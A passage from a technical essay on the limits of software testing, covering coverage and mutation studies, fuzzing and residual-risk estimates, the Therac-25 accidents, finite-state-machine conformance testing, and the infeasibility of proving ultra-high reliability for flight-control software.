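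They also calculated a score that counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs. This is closer to the FFmpeg case, where the tests ran the faulty line. Among suites of the same size, this score's correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even without controlling for size, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code without detecting many of the changes in it.

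The stricter kinds of coverage predicted the scores no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in aviation might add cost without improving quality. Their data don't go that far, because they did not measure MC/DC and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, whereas the aviation rule concerns suites that reach 100%. Some earlier studies had found that the benefits appear only when coverage is very high. Another weakness is that they treated every mutant the developers' full suite failed to kill as equivalent, which for Apache POI meant 35% of all mutants.

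### The dispute over suite size

Gopinath and others reached a different conclusion at the same conference in 2014. They reported a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutation scores across about 250 Java projects, and found that adding suite size to their model did not improve it.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict. Gopinath and Holmes are both co-authors, so each side of the dispute was partly reviewing its own work. The team argues that size should not be treated as a confounder, a separate cause that makes coverage and fault detection rise together. Developers write tests to exercise parts of the program, and the number of tests is a by-product. If raising coverage makes a suite both larger and better, holding size fixed removes much of the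 effect researchers want to measure. The correlations alone cannot show which causal explanation is right.

They also found a statistical problem in a later study by Papadakis and others, which correlated mutation scores with the detection of real faults. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, so when nearly all suites detect it, there is little variation for the mutation score to correlate with. One of the faults came with a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect it. A random tenth of the pool has about a 0.9²³, or 9%, chance of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites detect the fault. The correlation then cannot exceed about 0.56, however well the mutation score predicts detection. The limit is even lower for many other faults.

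This objection does not carry over directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that a suite killed, rather than whether it detected one fault. The argument about size does apply to them, but whether it is convincing depends on the question. Someone who has two suites of 300 tests each and wants to know if the one with more coverage is better can reasonably hold size fixed, but doing so is little help in deciding which test to write next.

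Chen and colleagues ran an experiment on 231 real faults that developers had repaired in open-source Java programs. For each fault, they picked existing tests in random order, keeping only those that increased coverage, until no remaining test could increase it. They repeated this 100 times, did the same with mutants in place of coverage, and compared the results with random sets of tests of the same size.

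Tests chosen for coverage found the real faults more often than the same number of random tests. They also did at least as well as tests chosen to kill mutants, until no remaining test could add coverage. After that, choosing tests to kill mutants worked better, and choosing for coverage first and then for mutants worked best. When Chen and colleagues took a suite that detected a fault and kept only the tests needed for full coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Suites they reduced using mutants mostly still detected it.

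So coverage is a decent way to choose tests, at least early on. It is much less useful as evidence that the chosen tests are enough, and the two papers don't really disagree on this.

### Fuzzing

Most automated testing of FFmpeg is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. The widely used fuzzer AFL starts with valid files and changes them at random. If a changed file makes the program being tested follow a new path through its code, AFL keeps the file and later changes it further. Over time, AFL can build up inputs that purely random generation would almost never produce.

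Fuzzing usually relies on a simple oracle that counts any crash as a failure. Testers often add AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes the program crash whenever it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The oracle then reliably detects memory errors that occur during a test, but a decoder that shows the wrong picture without crashing will still pass.

According to FFmpeg's code history, continuous fuzzing found at least ten of the faults that its developers repaired in about ten days of March 2026, around the time they fixed the slice table. But fuzzing relies on coverage to identify promising inputs. AFL treats two inputs as equivalent if they take the same branches roughly the same number of times. It will probably discard a file with 40,000 slices in a frame because the file looks much like one with 30,000, so nothing leads the search towards 65,535.

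People who set up a fuzzer can also accidentally exclude the inputs that cause a failure. Galloway (2024), a security engineer at Google, described such a case in dav1d, a decoder for the newer AV1 video format. The fuzzing set-up limited frames to a total of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, but the decoder had no default limit on 64-bit computers. Galloway removed the limit and ran the fuzzer with several threads and a tool that detects arithmetic errors. The fuzzer then found an integer overflow.

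A good coverage figure may leave out much of the code that a user runs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of Poppler, a PDF library that had above-average coverage in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Fuzzing still missed a serious vulnerability in Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler. Poppler depends on many other libraries, and the fuzzer received no feedback about which parts of their code it had reached.

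Such gaps seem to be common. Carlini and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection. The runs produced 595 crashes in the two least severe of their five categories and a few in the more severe ones.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has not yet seen

When a fuzzer has run for a day without a crash, its users want to know how much they can conclude from that. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species their traps have missed. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path it takes through the program, together with whether it crashes, corresponds to the animal's species.

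The method uses the species seen exactly once. Suppose that an input takes a certain path with probability p. The probability that n inputs all miss the path and the next one takes it is

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that exactly one of n + 1 inputs takes it is

(n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ,

because any of the n + 1 could be the one. This is n + 1 times as large. Adding up over all paths, the chance that the next input takes a new path is, on average, equal to the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. With millions of inputs, the difference between n and n + 1 doesn't matter. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

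Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After a day it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had come up once, so the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. AFL found no crashes after a week.

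A first crash would count as a new species, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes. Böhme calls this the residual risk. After a day, the estimate means that at least 99.9999% of the inputs AFL generates repeat behaviour already observed. This is not the probability that the program has no faults, so Böhme's argument against Dijkstra, that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, is too generous.

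The formula for random tests gives a tighter limit than the Good-Turing estimate. If more than about one input in 42 million caused a crash, a day of fuzzing would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it tracks how quickly the fuzzer is still discovering new behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries. The chance of finding a particular error therefore increases during the run, so an estimate based on past inputs may be too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes this problem and proposes estimators that correct for it.

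The estimate can instead be too high when the species are pieces of code rather than whole paths, because one input may run hundreds of new pieces at once and each is counted separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input had run. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, with AFL's coverage guidance switched off, 425 pieces of code had run exactly once, but they came from only 59 inputs. When the same number of inputs was then run again, 58 reached something new, so the new estimate was almost exactly right and the old one was about seven times too high. The new method did less well on the image library libpng, where after six hours both methods predicted nine such inputs and only one appeared. Across eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's.

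Better statistics can't remove the dependence on the fuzzer, because the estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate, weighted by how often it generates them. This matters most for security, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. The guarantee doesn't cover a person or language model that reads FFmpeg's source code and deliberately builds a frame with 65,536 slices.

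## Failures that depend on earlier inputs: the Therac-25

The Pentium gives the same wrong quotient every time it divides the same two numbers, so a tester who tries that pair once will see the failure. A program is harder to test when its response also depends on earlier inputs. It can respond correctly to a key press hundreds of times and then fail on the same key press because of what came before. Two faults of this kind contributed to a series of massive radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, between 1985 and 1987.

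### Software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the Therac-25 from late 1982. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. According to *Medical Devices*, an appendix in Leveson's later book *Safeware*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

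The machine fired a beam of electrons in two modes. For shallow tumours it used the electrons themselves, and magnets swept the narrow beam across a wider area. For deeper tumours it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. This took a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter in front of the patient absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. A third position, used for lining up the patient, held only a mirror and a light. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it to a safe level.

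An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was in place. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years, reusing routines from the older machines. AECL mostly tested the complete system and did little testing of the separate parts of the program. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned this, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

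In March 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident, with a probability for each event. AECL assigned 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and justified neither number. Judging by the report's assumptions, both covered only breakdowns of the computer's hardware. AECL left out any remaining programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had already reduced them, and so treated tests as evidence that bugs were absent.

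### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single dose in radiotherapy is around 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
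| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications |

AECL's engineers tested machines after several of these accidents and found nothing. They could not reproduce the Hamilton failure, but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. They modified it and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although AECL admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. Three months after the modification, a patient at Yakima developed a strange striped burn, and the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose because of this claim.

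After the first accident in Tyler, two engineers spent a day running tests but again did not reproduce it. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the next overdose happened four days later.

### Editing within eight seconds

Leveson and Turner could explain the Tyler accidents in more detail than the earlier ones, largely thanks to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager. Both times, the operator typed `x` for X-rays when the prescription called for `e` for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other values and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

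On the first occasion, the display also showed a dose of 6 units instead of 202. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. The display was her only oracle because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Its dose reading was badly wrong because the beam was strong enough to saturate the instruments that measured the dose.

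After the second accident, Hager and the operator repeated what she had done until they got the same error message. Whether it appeared depended on how fast they typed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type quickly.

Several tasks ran on the computer at the same time and passed information through shared variables. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable. Another task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match. The data-entry routine read the high byte, looked up the beam settings and then set the magnets that bend the beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.

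While it waited for the magnets, the program ran a short delay routine several times. This routine was supposed to detect any changes the operator made to the prescription, but it checked for them only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. For the rest of the eight seconds, the data-entry routine missed any change to the mode or energy.

If an operator changed X-rays to electrons while the magnets were being set, the turntable moved to its electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine checked only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, and treatment went ahead. The program apparently never compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

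Such faults are called race conditions, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. In Tyler, it depended on whether the operator finished the correction before the magnets were set. Two testers can therefore press the same keys in the same order and get different results, and the slower one sees nothing wrong. Experienced operators, who type quickly, are more likely to trigger the failure than an engineer working carefully through a checklist.

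AECL repaired the fault by clearing the flag only after all the magnets were ready and by adding a variable to record whether the cursor was still at the bottom of the screen. When it sent its test results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a reviewer noticed that the edits in the table had no effect, the opposite of what AECL wanted to prove. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and promised to repeat the test.

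The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses blew on his machine whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then hardly at all for months. He found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused this. The students had a different operational profile from trained staff, so they triggered a fault that trained staff rarely did. The fault injured nobody because the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off.

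### The 256th pass

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Once the operator had entered a prescription, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times per treatment, until everything was ready. On each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. If Class3 was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position. But Class3 was one byte long, so it could count no higher than 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the program skipped the check.

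In January 1987 an operator at Yakima turned the turntable to its light position to line up a patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back. He happened to give it when Class3 was zero, so nothing stopped the beam from coming on at full strength with only the mirror in its way.

FFmpeg's slice counter failed in a similar way, when it reached a value that the programmer had reserved for something else. Everything that led to that failure was in one video file, which anyone could run again, but the events that led to the failure at Yakima were spread over the seconds before the command, and no record of them survived.

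The computer started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each of these slots, Class3 was zero for a tenth of a second in about every 26 seconds, and a command given at a random moment had one chance in 256 of coming while it was zero. The real chance of an overdose must have been much smaller, probably because something else had to coincide too, or the machines would have injured far more people. The Tyler clinic alone treated more than 500 patients, some in many sessions, in the two years before its first serious accident.

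AECL fixed the bug by setting Class3 to a constant non-zero number instead of adding one to it. The variable only had to indicate that a check was due, so the counting served no purpose.

Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. He thought testing was unlikely to find every error that occurs only when an operator acts within a narrow window, and that designers should therefore make sure such errors can't cause a catastrophe. AECL eventually added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse that is too strong, and a separate turntable sensor, which several groups had recommended after the Hamilton accident. Miller could not say that all the dangerous software faults were gone, but he was confident the new safety features would prevent another disaster.

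*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that AECL also revised its safety analysis, assuming a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software failures based on the machine's past performance. AECL was at least admitting that software can fail, but it applied the same rate to every kind of software error, which the sidebar compares to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. An outside consultant also read the code that controlled the beam's energy and sweeping, and found no path through it that would go wrong. The code was too complex for much confidence in this result, so AECL fitted interlocks for those functions as well.

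### Counting histories

If an agent can receive |P| different percepts at each step, there are |P|ᵗ possible percept histories of length t. With ten percepts and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories. A computer that tried a billion histories a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. An operator choosing among ten useful keys produces one such history in 20 key presses. This count leaves out the time between presses, which was very important in the Tyler accidents.

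Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with a self-driving taxi that drives by looking up each history of camera input in a table. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with 1,080 by 720 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, it produces about 2 × 10¹² bits in an hour. The number of possible one-hour histories is 2 to that power, which is a 1 followed by roughly 600 billion zeros.

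A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it can take into account at once. If there are 100,000 different tokens and the context holds a million of them, there are 100,000 to the power of a million possible full contexts, which is a 1 followed by five million zeros.

There are too many histories to test every one, but there is less to test than these numbers suggest, because a program may treat many histories alike. Set-Up Test could run any number of times, so the number of possible histories was unlimited, but they could leave Class3 with only 256 different values. The program's next action depends on the value, not on how it came about.

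A system whose output depends on earlier inputs is usually modeled as a finite-state machine. The machine has a finite set of states, and when it receives an input a in state s, it produces an output λ(s, a) and moves to a next state δ(s, a). Earlier inputs affect its behavior only through its current state. For the Therac-25's counter, a tester who knows about the 256 values needs only 256 tests, giving the "set" command after each number of extra passes from 0 to 255. A tester who doesn't know about them can't tell how many passes to try.

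### A lock of unknown length

Edward Moore began the mathematical study of such tests in a 1956 paper on thought experiments with machines that the experimenter cannot open. He proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about its size.

Suppose a sealed box has three buttons and a lamp. According to its specification, the lamp never lights. The box may be empty, in which case it has one state and meets the specification. But it may contain a combination lock that lights the lamp after a particular sequence of k presses and starts again after a wrong one. The lock needs only k states, to count how many correct presses it has received in a row.

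If a tester presses a thousand buttons and the lamp stays off, the test rules out some locks, but a lock with a combination of 1,001 presses would have behaved the same way. However many buttons the tester presses, a longer combination remains possible. More generally, Lee and Yannakakis observe in *Conformance Testing* that for any specification and any test sequence, it is easy to construct an incorrect machine that produces all the right outputs on that sequence.

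If the tester knows that the combination has at most ten presses, they can try all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten. Testing can therefore prove a black box correct if somebody can guarantee how large it is.

### The W-method

This holds for finite-state machines in general. In 1973 M. P. Vasilevskii proved that when a faulty machine has no more states than its specification, a test sequence of moderate length can distinguish the two. He did not give an efficient way to construct the sequence. Tsun Chow of Bell Laboratories gave one for machines that can be reset, now called the W-method.

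Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, used a small program that prints the comments in a text, where a comment starts with `/*` and ends with `*/`. It distinguishes three inputs: a slash, a star and any other character. It has four states, which respond to a slash or a star as follows:

| State | Situation | Response to `/` | Response to `*` |
|---|---|---|---|
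| 1 | Outside a comment | Ignore | Ignore |
| 2 | Just after a slash outside a comment | Ignore | Empty the store |
| 3 | Inside a comment | Store the character | Store the character |
| 4 | Just after a star inside a comment | Print the comment | Store the character |

No two rows have the same pair of responses. A tester can therefore identify a state by bringing the program to it twice, entering a slash the first time and a star the second. A set of input sequences that distinguishes every pair of states this way is called W.

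The method tests each of the twelve transitions, one for every combination of a state and an input. For each transition, the tester resets the program, takes it to the state where the transition starts, applies the input, and then applies a sequence from W to check that the program has reached the right next state. The tester repeats this for every sequence in W. For example, the test `/**/*` takes the program into a comment and out again, and the last star checks that it has returned to state 1. After the tester removes tests that are just the beginning of a longer one, 18 remain, with 66 characters in total.

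Suppose a program has at most four states and passes all 18 tests. It has shown four different pairs of responses, so it must have exactly four states, each corresponding to one in the table. The tests have also confirmed the output and next state of every transition, so the program is correct on every possible text, including texts of a million characters that nobody has tried.

Chow applied this to designs, with a person judging the responses against an informal description of what the program should do. His version assumes a limit on the number of states in the correct design. Testers today more often start from a correct finite-state machine and run the tests on a program whose internals they can't see. The theorem covers both cases because it requires only one known machine and a limit on the size of the other.

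The unknown machine may have more states than the known one. If the known machine has n states and the unknown one has up to m, two different states may respond identically to W and behave differently only several inputs later. Chow therefore inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs before the final check. He proved that each further input is enough to separate at least one more state from the others, so the tester never needs longer sequences.

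This makes the test suite grow exponentially. With three inputs and ten extra states, the suite becomes 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times as large, so the comment printer needs 1,062,882 tests instead of 18. A computer running a million tests a second finishes them in about a second. With 20 extra states, the tests would take 17 hours, and with 40, about seven million years. No method can avoid this growth altogether, because the extra states might form a combination lock.

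Branch coverage is much weaker than this. Chow showed that tests which run every transition once will find any wrong output, but may miss a transition to the wrong next state. That mistake only shows up in later outputs, and the tests may stop before then or continue with inputs that happen to give the right outputs.

Chow tried his method by hand on three real designs. For a graphics system with seven states and 18 inputs, it took about 400 tests and found eight errors, all of which branch coverage would also have found. For a process control system with five states, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that branch coverage could have missed. The third design, for telephone switching, was too large to use directly, so he cut it down to 11 states and five inputs. When he published the article, he had checked only a few of the 135 tests for this design and had found no errors. These trials are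 too small to show much about how often the method finds errors missed by tests that take less work.

### Real agents and the theorem's conditions

The theorem assumes that the number of states is limited, that the machine always responds the same way from the same state, and that it can be reliably returned to its starting state. Real agents vary a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

The limit on the number of states is the hardest to justify. Any program on a real computer has a finite number of states, but the limit set by its memory is too large to be useful. The Therac-25's computer had a "32K" memory. Even if this means 32,768 bytes rather than larger units, the memory could be in 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ states, a number with almost 79,000 digits. Chow left the choice of this limit, m, to human judgement, usually based on the design itself. He also required that no counters or other variables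 affect the order of operations, unless they have few enough values for the tester to treat each value as a separate state.

Class3 is the kind of variable he had to exclude. A simplified Therac-25 might have two inputs: another pass of Set-Up Test and the "set" command. Its specification needs one state, in which the program always checks the turntable, but the actual program has 256. A tester who allows for 255 extra states but doesn't know how they are connected has to try about 2²⁵⁵ input sequences, or 6 × 10⁷⁶. A tester who has read the code needs 256 tests. AECL's repair removed the counter's extra states.

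For a language model, the state includes everything in its context, so the obvious upper limit on how many states it can have is a number with five million zeros. The model surely treats many of those contexts alike, but a tester who sees only its outputs can't tell which. An agent that also keeps notes in files between conversations has even more possible states.

The requirement that a machine respond consistently is easier to meet, at least in part. The Tyler accidents looked random, but the machine's behaviour becomes much more regular if a tester counts the time of each key press as part of the input. Language models usually choose each token at random from probabilities they calculate, so a test that passes once may fail the next time. A tester can make a model always choose the most probable token, but the results then apply to an agent that behaves differently from the one people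 use. Lee and Yannakakis also require that the machine not change during the tests, a condition that fails if the supplier replaces the model halfway through.

A chatbot without a memory is easy to reset reliably, since each new conversation starts from the same state, but an agent that has sent emails or moved objects around a room is much harder to reset. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* points out that each reset may require a person's help, which makes tests expensive. Frequent resets also divide testing into short runs, which are less likely to expose faults in states the tester did not allow for. If restarting the Therac-25 also restarted its counter, a tester who restarted it before every test and always gave the "set" command within 20 seconds would never have reached the 256th pass.

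Lee and Yannakakis describe a randomised method that constructs a suitable test sequence with high probability even when the reset is unreliable. The sequence is longer than with a reliable reset, and the method still requires a limit on the number of states.

Testing is also easier if the machine reports its state. If the reports are accurate, the tester no longer needs W and only has to go through every transition once, reading the state each time. Users of the Therac-25 asked AECL for a printed log to help them diagnose faults. AECL refused because the computer did not have enough memory for one.

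### Recent work on complete test suites

A test suite is complete if every faulty machine within the assumed limits fails at least one of its tests. Researchers are still working out when the standard methods produce complete suites. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) uses the example of a thermostat to show that the W-method and two of its successors, the Wp and HSI methods, can produce incomplete suites for some classes of system. The usual criterion for telling two states apart is too weak for these systems, so a faulty machine can pass every test. With a stricter criterion, all three methods produce complete suites.

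A small change to a program can add many states, as a one-byte counter does, so assuming only a few extra states is rarely safe. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) replaces the limit on the number of states with an assumption meant to be more realistic, that every state of the machine can be reached by one of a list of known input sequences followed by at most k more inputs. This permits far more than k extra states, because the number of states within reach can grow exponentially with k. The paper also gives a fairly fast way to check whether a tester can drop some of the tests without losing the guarantee.

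This is a better assumption for programs in which anything unusual happens soon after a familiar state. It does not help much with long counters or combination locks. In the simplified Therac-25, the state in which the program skips its check is 255 passes from the start, so k would have to be at least 255, and the number of tests would again be astronomical.

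## Showing one failure in a billion hours: flight-control software

A tester who can't try every sequence of inputs can still ask how often a program will fail. Civil aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) explain in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that this usually means a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. On a fly-by-wire airliner, a program sits between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. If the target covers bugs in that program, someone has to check whether the program meets it.

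### How a deterministic program can have a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, so the absolute-value function fails on the same single input however long it has been in use. For this reason, some software experts used to think probabilities of failure were meaningless, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Littlewood (2000) sets out the reply in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which is that nobody knows when the next bad input will arrive, so the randomness comes from the operational profile rather than the program.

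Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a program handles K inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability p of making it fail. As in the Pentium calculation, the program gets through n inputs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it fails within t hours is therefore

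1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ,

because 1 − p is almost exactly e⁻ᵖ when p is small. Kp is the failure rate per hour, and 1/(Kp) is the mean time to failure.

This is a crude model of a flight. Sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so failures probably come in bursts. Also, p may be higher during landing than in level flight. If p varies, testers need even more data, because they have to estimate p separately for each stage.

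### Billions of hours

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a 10-hour flight. This equals 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the usual target. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They thought test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

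The testers would learn little from waiting for one failure anyway. Suppose they set the pass mark so that a program that just meets the target has a 5% chance of failing the test. A program ten times worse would still pass about 60% of the time. To reduce that chance to around 1%, the testers have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

The calculation is simpler when there are no failures, which is the result testers hope for. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it applies equally to demands, hours of running or miles driven. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

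| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time on one copy (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Even an airline fleet of ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate the hours in the last row. By contrast, the 2,700 hours of use that AECL's manager quoted for the Therac-25 would have supported a claim of one failure in 900 hours, if nothing had gone wrong in that time.

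### Starting from ignorance

A 95% confidence level means that a program that misses the target would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. This is different from the chance that this particular program meets the target. To estimate that, an assessor has to take a Bayesian approach, starting with a prior belief about the program's failure rate and updating it with the test results.

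Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an assessor with no prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's belief in each λ is therefore proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over these beliefs gives the probability that the program survives another t hours:

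t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another thousand. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight requires a t₀ of about 10¹⁰ hours, which agrees with Butler and Finelli's figure.

Treating every failure rate as equally plausible puts nearly all the weight on absurdly high rates. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this was unrealistic, so they also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied by a short test. Suppose the assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

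### Removing bugs one at a time

Programs usually improve during testing because programmers fix the bugs the tests reveal. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how reliable the latest version is. If this method worked, nobody would need to test the latest version for billions of hours.

Butler and Finelli tried it on six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, which amounts to assuming that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, a 10-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But testers have to find the 23rd bug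 before anyone can repair it, and it causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. A1's last three repairs each cut the failure probability by less than half, while on the line each repair cuts it by three quarters. The figures also depend on the line holding for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

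Littlewood also points out that, even for modest targets, a repair can introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how much worse it might make the program. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running time since the last change, so the rule of three applies again.

Growth slows because the bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In a 1984 study of problem reports on nine IBM products, Edward Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. The table below shows the figures for the first product, which are typical, as reproduced by Littlewood. The last column is calculated from the other two.

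| Mean time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In Adams's study, the most troublesome 2% of faults caused about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest third caused less than 1%. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concluded from this that testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures, but that confuses the share of faults with the share of failures.

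Rare faults hardly matter for most software, but they do when the target is one failure in a billion hours. A fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years has a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If that failure were catastrophic, this fault alone would produce a rate about 23 times the aviation limit.

### Running the tests faster

Test time depends on how many inputs the program receives in use and how quickly the tester can try each one. If a test takes R seconds, the expected time to the first failure is R × Kt/P, where Kt is the number of inputs in a flight and P is the permitted probability of failure. Butler and Finelli worked this out for their 10-hour example, with a tenth of a second per test:

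| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Enough testing is therefore feasible for a system that receives an input once a month, but a flight-control program needs at least ten inputs a second, and the tester can't lower that rate. They also expected slower systems to take longer to process each input, so the estimates in the lower rows may be too optimistic.

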